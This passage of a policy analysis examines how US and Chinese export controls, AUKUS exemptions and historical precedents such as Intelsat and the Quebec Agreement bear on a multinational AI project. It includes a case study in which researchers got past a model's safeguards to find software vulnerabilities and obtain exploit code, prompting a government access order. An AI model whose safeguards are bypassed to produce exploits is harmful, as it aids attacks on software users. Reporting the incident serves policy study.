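| The US approves one agreement naming everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A general licence permits a whole class of transfers in advance, so the number of applications does not have to rise with the number of flows. If each of 30 members issued one, the project would need 30 licences instead of 870 separate permissions. Exemptions for country groups have much the same effect. A new member from Group A:5 may require no additional licences for some technologies, although its companies still have to follow the exemption's conditions.

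ITAR offers similar shortcuts for some allies. Squire Patton Boggs' *ITAR Handbook* (2023) includes open general licences that let certain organisations in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom pass on American defence items. GovInfo (2022) lists special comprehensive export authorisations for NATO, Australia, Japan and Sweden. A technical assistance agreement can also cover several partners, but adding one changes the agreement's scope and so needs approval. A project that grew from nine members to thirty might need 21 amendments if the new members joined one at a time, but could need only one if they all joined on the same day.

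The founding treaty could make many of these permissions unnecessary. Under eCFR's *Transfers by or for the United States Government*, an American government agency needs no ITAR licence for transfers in a cooperative project if a binding international agreement provides for them. A private company can use the same exemption when it acts for the agency. The exemption would suit a project in which governments direct the work, but it does not cover an agency that merely forwards a company's private sales.

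The exemption applies only to ITAR, so the project would still have to comply with the EAR and get any other required approvals. It cannot override an American arms embargo, and any new user or use that the agreement does not cover needs separate approval. Negotiators who expected the project to grow could write the treaty to cover later members, though the United States might hesitate to approve countries it could not yet name.

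### Why the least trusted member can set the limit

The number of permissions does not measure how much each partner may receive. If everyone in a laboratory works on the same code, they can share only the parts that all of them are allowed to see. Suppose the code has 100 parts and the US government would release 90 of them to each of eight partners. The partners could share 90 parts if the same ten were withheld from everyone, but only 20 if a different ten were withheld from each. Adding a ninth partner allowed to see only five parts would reduce the shared code to five parts at most, however much the other eight were allowed to see.

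Adding a member can never increase the amount of technical information that every member may see, and adding an untrusted country can sharply reduce it. The project could avoid this by keeping that country out of sensitive work, but it would then have to separate staff and files. In the club calculation, the legal burden of adding a member would therefore be close to zero for some countries and very large for others.

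Waiting periods can work the same way. The State Department must notify Congress before approving certain agreements, including any for manufacturing significant military equipment abroad. It must then wait at least 15 days if the agreement involves NATO, a NATO member, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand or South Korea, and at least 30 days for any other country. All eight partners in Forethought's plan qualify for the shorter wait. If Taiwan joined the same agreement, everyone would presumably have to wait at least 30 days. That is a small delay for a new project, but it would matter more if members often needed to change such an agreement.

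The choice of country can matter a lot to Forethought's plan to split the encrypted model weights among the founders. Under both regimes, sending or storing unclassified data abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects the data and nobody gives a third party the means to decrypt them. So the founders could probably store their pieces without licences, but giving a foreign government a working key would generally need the same permission as giving it the data.

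Neither ITAR nor the EAR clearly addresses a decryption key split among several governments. The founders could argue that no single part allows access, so they would need permission only when they combined the parts. Regulators might disagree, because the parts are meant to decrypt the weights eventually. If China later joined and stored its part at home, the encryption exemption would not cover that part, because both sets of rules exclude storage in countries such as China.

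### Intelsat and the International Space Station

Intelsat gave its members free access to the inventions and technical data that its own work produced. But Forethought reports that Intelsat, as an international organisation, struggled to get technical information from American military satellite systems because of ITAR.

This is only weak evidence for keeping an AI project small. Intelsat had difficulty because it was an international organisation, and under today's definition such a body would be a foreign person whether it had two member states or thirty. Intelsat also achieved global coverage in 1969 without the military information. An AI project could find it harder to do without such information if the most capable models came out of military programmes.

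An American company, Comsat, managed Intelsat's system. An AI project could similarly have an American company train the model and give members only the finished model, or only the right to send it requests, so fewer foreign engineers would need to see American technology. But if the allies' engineers could not inspect the training code, their governments would have to trust the company's account of what it had trained the model to do. This would weaken the influence over the model's values that Forethought wants the allies to have.

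The International Space Station brought together a larger and less trusting group. Fifteen governments, including the United States and Russia, signed its intergovernmental agreement in 1998. The agreement commits partners to transfer the technical data needed to do their share of the work. There are normally no restrictions on data about how the parts fit together and operate safely, but partners can mark detailed design and manufacturing data for protection. The agreement does not require any partner to break its own export laws.

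This arrangement works because each partner can build its own module and share little more than how it connects to the rest. Training an AI model is harder to divide, since changes to the data or the code can affect the whole model. Different members of an AI project could still build data centres, supply chips or test the finished model without seeing the training code. But if engineers from every member developed the model together, they would have to share the kind of detailed knowledge that the station's partners could mostly keep to themselves.

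## How export controls have been applied to AI models and chips

A week before it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for global access to advanced AI chips. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Close allies could use exceptions to the licence requirement, while China and countries under American arms embargoes faced the strictest limits. All other countries could buy chips under certain conditions.

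The rule also put model weights on the Commerce Control List, under a new entry, 4E091, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. A developer would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with more than a set amount of computation, though here too the rule made exceptions for allies.

The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal would probably have done well under these terms. The rule wrote the preference for allies into the regulations, so partner governments could plan around it. It would also have given a joint project a reason to stay small, because admitting a middle-tier country would probably have meant extra conditions and licence applications.

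Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, and the Commerce Department told its enforcement officials not to apply it. The rule was never enforced, but its text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it in November 2026. In the meantime, the United States had no working control on exports of AI models until June 2026, when Commerce wrote one that applied only to a single company.

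### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon reported that they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of the report, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

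Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for every customer, including Americans.

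In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic thought the danger was slight, and it later found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

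The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but under the order its British staff could not use the model without an American licence. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since the order treated Britain no worse than China, but that does little to reassure an ally that expected better treatment.

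On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The approved partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. A Dutch engineer working for an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5, but a power company in the Netherlands still could not.

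The second letter left out Fable 5, the version that Anthropic had considered safe enough for the public. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff therefore still needed a licence to use Fable 5, but not to use the version with fewer safeguards. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected cybersecurity partners | The public |
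| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with wider access still under discussion | The public |

Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says it settled these terms with American officials and companies, although the order had cut off citizens of every allied country.

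After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. The government put similar pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, although no export order was reported. A treaty that settled only the export-law question would not address this informal control.

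### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but this was the first to cover every foreign person in the world.

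The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a section of the EAR on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is hard to apply to an order that also covered Canadians. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it meant.

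It is less clear whether Anthropic exports anything when a person in Toronto types a question and gets an answer, or when a Canadian does so in California, where Commerce would have to show a deemed export. Harvard Law Review doubts that either counts as an export, and much of the existing guidance supports that view. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. In 2016, BIS said that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

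Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill is only modest evidence that BIS lacks this power now, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm powers that an agency already claims.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving someone access begins to resemble handing over part of the model. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

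The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another legal basis for the controls, that some of the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology. An answer that explained how to make a controlled weapon part could be an example. That seems right, but it would justify controls only on particular answers, and the letter covered the models as a whole. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority "plausible" while the facts were still unclear.

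The Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights was still on the control list in June 2026, but Commerce could not have achieved the same effect with it because Anthropic's customers never received weights.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government over the controls. It had a contract to use Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Its complaint argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion wanted the judge to vacate the order, but Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit began. It is unclear whether the case is still active. A judge might well consider it moot, which would leave unresolved whether the government has the power to control cloud access to models.

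The sceptics seem to have the better reading of the current rules. But for a joint project, it may matter more that Anthropic complied within hours and the models were unavailable for 18 days, far less time than a court would normally need to decide such a case. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging the risks of a frontier model. Without one, a partner government cannot predict what would lead to another order or how long it would last.

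### The November 2026 rule on chips

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled remote access differently, by attaching conditions to chip exports. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on the 19th as an interim final rule, which applies while the public can still comment on it. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to an organisation based in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China. Shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export, so BIS does not need to argue that logging in to a computer is one too.

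The rule also applies to chips that have already arrived. If a data centre later starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people on a shopping site, are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. Frontier developers train their models on many times that number.

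Suppose a joint project has data centres in Germany, Japan and Canada and admits a Chinese laboratory as a member. If the laboratory used the equivalent of 1,000 H100s in Germany, the project would need an American licence for the chips there. Spreading the work over the three countries might not help, because BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres run as one system. The project could keep the laboratory below the threshold, but then China's membership would not include enough computing power for frontier work. A licence could still be granted, since BIS says it will judge applications case by case.

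The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with headquarters in the United States, and foreign companies they own, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company could therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could.

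It is unclear whether an international project based in Washington would count as a company for this purpose. A European project such as EFAI would not have an American headquarters, so it would need licences to put advanced chips in any of the five countries. None of these countries is on Forethought's list of founders, but Singapore and Brazil would be natural candidates for a wider group.

The commerce secretary can also add countries to the list after consulting other officials, and BIS warns that it may downgrade the export status of a country that tolerates evasion. A country that needs no licence for chips when it joins a project could therefore need one a year later.

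### China's controls on AI technology

China restricts exports of technology through a catalogue with two parts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that nobody may export the technologies in the first part, while those in the second are subject to restrictions and government review. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters.

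The additions were still a draft when the public comment period ended on 15 November. The best-known addition would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), according to Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies* (2026). The proposed controls would not cover technology that developers have already released openly, and future open releases would get automatic licences.

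The announcement also requires companies to register the deal with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any of the 40 technologies, a rule that took effect the day it was published. A company must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its use, and give the expected price. The rule covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and any change that puts its owner under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must also register deals already under way, and the rule lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The draft would let the government stop these exports, which it cannot do through registration alone.

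Under China's draft, installing a restricted model on computers outside the country would count as an export of technology, but letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface would not, according to a spokesperson in the Ministry of Commerce's answers to reporters (2026). China has therefore proposed to leave out the kind of access that the US Commerce Department tried to control in June. The United States has just removed its list entry for model weights, while China is preparing to add one.

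Suppose a Chinese member offered a restricted model with three trillion parameters for the project to run and improve in Germany. Under the draft, this would count as an installation abroad and need a Chinese licence. The licence might be automatic, because the ministry promises easier treatment for joint research that uses foreign resources and for models that Chinese companies install on their own cloud systems abroad. But if the Chinese researchers used enough of the German computers, the project would also need an American licence for the chips, and either government could then stop the work.

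The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, which would make some Chinese contributions impossible. A project testing how well its model could write such code might be unable to use Chinese work on the subject, even for defence.

The Chinese ministry also promises more support for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China backs, when they share technology or write rules together. A US-led project could not count on the same support, even if China joined it.

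### Controls a joint project would face now

The rules differ greatly depending on what the project shares.

| What the project shares | American controls | Chinese controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No entry on the control list since November 2026, but Commerce can require a licence by letter | Draft restriction above two trillion parameters; exporters must already register |
| Training code and methods | No entry made specifically for AI models; some technology related to advanced chips needs a licence | Draft covers 23 AI technologies; exporters must already register |
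| Answers from a model in the cloud | No general licence requirement, but Commerce claimed the power to impose one in June 2026 | Outside the draft |
| Advanced chips | Licences for China, the five newly listed countries and some others, and for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese organisations | The draft does not cover products made with the listed technologies |

The written rules are fairly light for the nine founding countries Forethought proposes. None of the United States' eight partners is in a location that triggers a licence requirement for advanced chips, and the main new restriction would affect them only if they served customers from China or another embargoed country. A group of close allies, whether it has nine members or thirty, therefore has a legal advantage over a group that includes China, and a smaller advantage over one that includes Singapore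 or Brazil.

Joining the small group would not protect an ally from an order like the one in June. It might even make such an order easier to impose. Anthropic had to cut off Americans because it could not tell who its users were, so much of the disruption fell on American customers, who had reason to complain. A joint project would probably know exactly which agencies were using its model, so the United States could cut off its eight partners and keep using the model itself.

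The project would need the fewest export licences if it kept its model in the United States and gave allies only remote access. But the allies would lose all use of the model if that access were cut off, so they have a reason to want their own working copy of the weights, which they could keep using even if the US Commerce Department ordered the project to stop serving them.

Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights falls between the two. Six of the eight allies would make up two thirds of the founders, so in principle they could unlock the model without the United States and run it in the project's data centres abroad. Doing so might break American export law, and a government that wanted to keep the power it used in June would have good reason to object to this part of the treaty.

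## How allies obtain exemptions from export controls

An ally that wanted to run the project's model without asking the US government each time would need permission written into American law. Hadshar and MacAskill, in Forethought's paper on Intelsat, expect information sharing to cause less trouble if only the Five Eyes countries take part. AUKUS is the best recent test of that idea. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, all Five Eyes members, formed this security partnership largely to share military technology.

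### Three years to an exemption

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS on 15 September 2021. Pillar One will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar Two covers joint development of other advanced military technology, including AI. The announcement did not change American export law, so an American company that joined a Pillar Two project usually still needed the State Department's approval under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

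An earlier attempt at reform came in 2007, when the United States signed defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia that let approved organisations trade without licences. The State Department didn't add the Australian treaty to ITAR until April 2013, in the Federal Register's *Implementation of the Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2013). The treaties left out many items, and they later covered fewer because Washington moved some items from ITAR to the Commerce Department's rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026). The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, counts AUKUS as at least the third attempt at reform.

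In December 2023, Congress passed a law that allowed a broader exemption. American law already required an exempt country to have export controls "at least comparable" to those of the United States. The new law required the State Department to exempt most defence trade with Britain or Australia once the president certified that the country met the main parts of this test.

The timetable therefore also depended on lawmakers in London and Canberra. The reforms relied on both allies copying American controls, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States*. Australia, for example, adopted a rule much like the American one on deemed exports, making it a crime to give certain controlled technology to some foreigners inside Australia without a permit. Harris (2024) reported in *When will AUKUS allies receive US export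 control exemptions?* that the State Department told Congress about the allies' progress in April 2024 but did not certify them. The department certified both in August.

| Step | Date | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders announce AUKUS | September 2021 | 0 |
| Congress passes the law | December 2023 | 27 |
| State Department certifies both allies | August 2024 | 35 |
| Exemption takes effect | September 2024 | 35½ |
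| State Department issues the final rule | December 2025 | 51½ |

Even the United States, Britain and Australia, close allies with a shared military purpose, needed almost three years and new legislation to establish an exemption. Most of that time passed before Congress acted. The rest of the process took only about eight months, partly because Britain and Australia had already begun changing their own laws. An AI project could save time by putting its exemption in the same bill that approves its founding treaty.

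### What the exemption covers

Section 126.7 of ITAR now lets approved organisations in the United States, Britain and Australia send one another defence items and technical data, including classified material, and help one another use them, without a licence. American companies qualify by registering with the State Department. British and Australian companies have to accept conditions and pass a joint review by their own government and the US government.

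The exemption does not apply to technologies on an excluded list. The State Department shortened this list after hearing from companies, and explained the changes in its interim rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024). The first draft had a specific exclusion for source code. The department dropped it, which would help any AI project whose code fell under ITAR.

The list still excludes much missile technology, some classified electronic-warfare equipment and some of the know-how for building crewed submarines. One commenter objected that the submarine entry would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS, but the US Department of State kept it in the final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). Britain and Australia have their own exclusion lists, and the department doesn't expect the three lists ever to match perfectly, because each is based on different national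 laws.

The main exemption also applies only within the three countries, and a single unapproved participant makes the whole transaction ineligible. American, British and Australian engineers could discuss a missile-guidance model if the technology wasn't on the list of exclusions, but they would need some other permission if a Japanese colleague joined the call. British companies still need American consent before sending a fourth country anything they make from the American data.

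The final rule added a second exemption, for supporting the three countries' armed forces, but did not shorten the excluded list (DLA Piper, 2026). The Commerce Department has separately removed licence requirements for sending a range of technologies to Britain and Australia, according to vLex's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade*. Those changes would probably matter more to a project building a general-purpose model.

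### Whether companies can use it

By December 2025, more than 700 British and Australian organisations had become approved users. The US Department of State found that about 18% of licence requests for the two countries over three months involved excluded technology. It processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days, so on these figures the exemption works well.

British companies seem less impressed. In September 2025, Fred Thomas, a member of the House of Commons Defence Committee, said they complain that they "still cannot really do anything" (Export Compliance Daily, *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears*, 2025). This is second-hand evidence, and exporters have commercial reasons to want lighter rules. Industry groups have also asked the State Department to take items off the excluded list (Export Compliance Daily, *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From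 Trade Controls, Researcher Says*, 2025).

Both accounts could be right, because a joint project usually needs many transfers. If a project needed ten, and each independently had an 18% chance of involving excluded technology, there would be only a 14% chance that none of them did. In practice, exclusions cluster in a few sensitive fields, so many projects would need no excluded technology while others would need it constantly. Pillar Two is for advanced military technology, so its projects are probably more likely than most to need it constantly.

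Some companies also seem to apply for licences they don't need. In February 2026, senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters encouraging companies to use exemptions where they could, "rather than defaulting to licence applications". The letters did not change the law, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026). The companies' caution is understandable, because applying for a licence gets them a written answer and wrongly relying on an exemption breaks the law.

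Even when an export exemption applies, the Pentagon must separately decide whether to release sensitive information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined that process in *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026). Pentagon officials told GAO that they had carried out 26 of 33 planned reforms.

In April 2026, the Commons Defence Committee concluded that AUKUS Pillar Two had "so far failed to deliver on its promise", according to longform.social. It recommended shelving, for now, proposals to bring in more countries. An exemption for technical data is of limited use to engineers who can't get permission to work in the laboratory. The committee also called for the three governments to remove barriers to workers moving between them, perhaps with an AUKUS visa, as Wired-Gov reports.

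### Canada's older exemption

Canada has had its own ITAR exemption for decades. Section 126.5 lets American companies send certain unclassified items without a licence to Canadian government bodies and registered Canadian companies. The recipients still need American approval to pass the items on, even to someone else in Canada.

The State Department narrowed this exemption in April 1999, after what it described as unauthorised exports and re-exports of American items sent to Canada. Canada agreed to tighten its controls that October, and the United States significantly widened the exemption in 2001 after Canada had done so, according to the Congressional Research Service. Canada was a neighbour, a NATO ally and a Five Eyes partner, but it still lost part of its access for about two years. The State Department could narrow the exemption by changing its own regulation. The AUKUS exemption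 is probably harder to withdraw outright because Congress ordered the department to grant it, but the department can still add technologies to the excluded list.

The AUKUS exemption does not cover transfers to or from Canada. When a commenter suggested including Canada, the State Department replied that Congress's law covered only Britain and Australia. New Zealand has neither this exemption nor one like Canada's. Even a project limited to the Five Eyes would therefore have to work under three sets of ITAR terms, one for Britain and Australia, one for Canada and one for New Zealand.

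Only some of the eight countries that would join the United States in Forethought's plan qualify for ITAR's special comprehensive authorisations, which can cover a whole commercial project.

| Partner | Country exemption from ITAR licences | Eligible for a special comprehensive authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, UK | AUKUS exemption | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian exemption | Yes, as a NATO member |
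| Germany, Netherlands | None | Yes, as NATO members |
| Japan | None | Yes |
| New Zealand, South Korea | None | No |

Washington may soon reduce these differences. Fleet White, the State Department official responsible for defence trade, said on 3 December 2026 that he expected a new general licence for trusted allies to begin in earnest in January 2027. It would approve certain transfers in advance, and he named South Korea as a beneficiary, according to The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026). But the licence would cover routine items of low sensitivity, so it probably would not cover a frontier model adapted for military use.

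### Britain and the atomic bomb

Allies have lost much more than a few exemptions this way. In August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which combined Britain's work on the atomic bomb with America's. The two countries promised not to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving third parties information about it.

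The rule on third parties soon caused trouble because, although only two governments had signed the Quebec Agreement, Britain and its scientists already had ties to France. Britain employed scientists who had worked in France before the war, and it had made commitments to them before the agreement. In late 1944, one of them, Hans von Halban, visited his former colleague Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. This infuriated General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, who feared France would learn about the joint work.

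Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full atomic collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries decided to end it. In November 1945, President Harry Truman signed a statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Less than nine months later, he signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped almost all of this cooperation. The act prohibited releasing secret atomic information to foreign countries, with no exception for Britain.

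Roosevelt had kept the Quebec Agreement secret, so most members of Congress voted without knowing it existed. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, later told Churchill that the law would have been different if he had known about the agreement. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had also made Congress more cautious. One of the spies was a British physicist who had worked at the joint laboratory in Montreal.

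Some congressional leaders were appalled to learn in 1947 that the agreement gave Britain a veto over America's use of the bomb. Britain gave up the veto in January 1948 in return for a limited exchange of information, and tested its own bomb in 1952. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only after Congress amended the law in July 1958 and the two governments signed a new agreement the next day, ending a break of almost 12 years.

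Having very few partners did not protect Britain, because Congress prohibited what presidents had promised. Congress could do the same to an AI agreement that a president made without it.

Allies in Forethought's plan might not be able to regain access the way Britain did. The 1958 law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" towards its own atomic weapons, and Britain qualified because it had built them alone. Allies that had accepted Forethought's limits on their own AI training might have no comparable capability to bargain with if Congress later cut them off. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 also did much to strengthen the case for renewed sharing, so even a capable ally might have to wait for a crisis.

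### What the Five Eyes ministers promised on AI

Home affairs, interior and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026, about two months after the United States lifted the order that had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. Their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), commits them to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", to support secure innovation and strengthen cybersecurity.

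This is a weak promise. The ministers did not specify who would get access, to which models or how soon. They set up no procedure for an ally that Washington cuts off, and they did not mention export licences. The communiqué is not legally binding, so an ally couldn't use it to challenge an American order.

The promise also came from home affairs and security ministers, who are responsible for matters such as policing, borders and terrorism rather than export licensing. An American homeland security official could sincerely promise timely access without having the power to issue an export licence.

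The ministers also discussed which characteristics of a model might require extra government scrutiny. Shared criteria could help allies predict the next restriction, though more scrutiny could also delay their access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that an American executive order already gives the US government a voluntary preview of certain models before any other trusted partner sees them. The government uses a classified threshold to decide which models qualify, so allies can't easily tell how long "timely" access might take.

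### What a founding treaty would need

A project that relied on American technology would need a president to sign the treaty and Congress to change the law. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The safest course would be for Congress to order the State and Commerce Departments to allow the project's transfers. The AUKUS law required the State Department to "immediately exempt" the relevant trade once the allies had qualified.

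Even with that wording, some companies argued that the law freed them from more than the need for a licence. The US Department of State disagreed and kept its registration and record-keeping requirements and its penalties. A law for an AI project should therefore specify which requirements it removes.

Each new member adds another legislature that may have to change its laws, but the first members don't have to wait for the slowest. The AUKUS law let the US president certify Britain and Australia separately. An AI treaty could likewise give each country access once its own export controls were ready.

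The project would also need a licence that covered all its work, including training code, model weights and test results. The Global Combat Air Programme, through which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter aircraft, is a working example. Britain has an open general licence specifically for the programme and updated it in September 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 10, 2026* (2026). On paper, a similar American licence could cover thirty countries as easily as nine, but the least trusted member would still limit what the licence could include.

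Common rules for vetting staff would prevent some of the problems that the engineer in the German laboratory had because of her former citizenship. Under ITAR, a British or Australian citizen who also holds another nationality can receive classified items from an approved organisation if any of the three AUKUS governments has cleared that person to roughly the American "secret" level. An AI treaty could go further by requiring all members to accept each other's clearances. This gets harder with each new member, because the United States would have to trust every member's background checks, even for people it might have rejected itself.

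The treaty could let members share technology freely within the project and require consent before anyone sent it outside. The AUKUS exemption works much like this, except that only the United States decides on transfers of American technology to other countries. Members of an AI project would have to agree on who gives consent for work that several countries produced together. Requiring every contributor's consent, as the Quebec Agreement did, would give each new contributor a veto, but under majority voting a country's technology might go to a state it distrusted.

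Protection against sudden withdrawal of an exemption would be the hardest term to secure. A State Department official can temporarily suspend or change ITAR rules under section 126.2, a power the department has used to keep certain intelligence-analytics software under control (Federal Register, 2026). Commerce can impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did on Anthropic. The law implementing the treaty could restrict both powers for the project, for example by requiring written reasons and a year's notice except in an emergency.

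Congress could still repeal those protections, because under American law a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. This gives allies another reason to want their own working copy of the weights.

The treaty should let the United States suspend one country without stopping the project for the others. Suppose each partner had a 2% chance each year of doing something that led the United States to suspend it. With eight partners, the chance of at least one suspension in a year would be 15%, and with twenty-nine it would be 44%. If any suspension stopped the whole project, every member would bear the risk created by all the others. Limiting the suspension to one country would avoid this, but it would make each ally easier to cut off.

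## What it costs to leave countries out

A country outside the project can still affect it by building a rival model, hiring away researchers, withholding a machine that the members need, or ignoring the members' decisions. The theory of clubs leaves out most of these effects.

### Racing against the countries left out

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

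A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. Every team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, but that makes winning worth less. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its own level of safety.

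The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance is 1 − µ/(en), or zero when µ is at least en. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins and chooses safety of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The table uses these formulas with µ = 2, which means the range of capabilities is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

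| Teams | Enmity (e) | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

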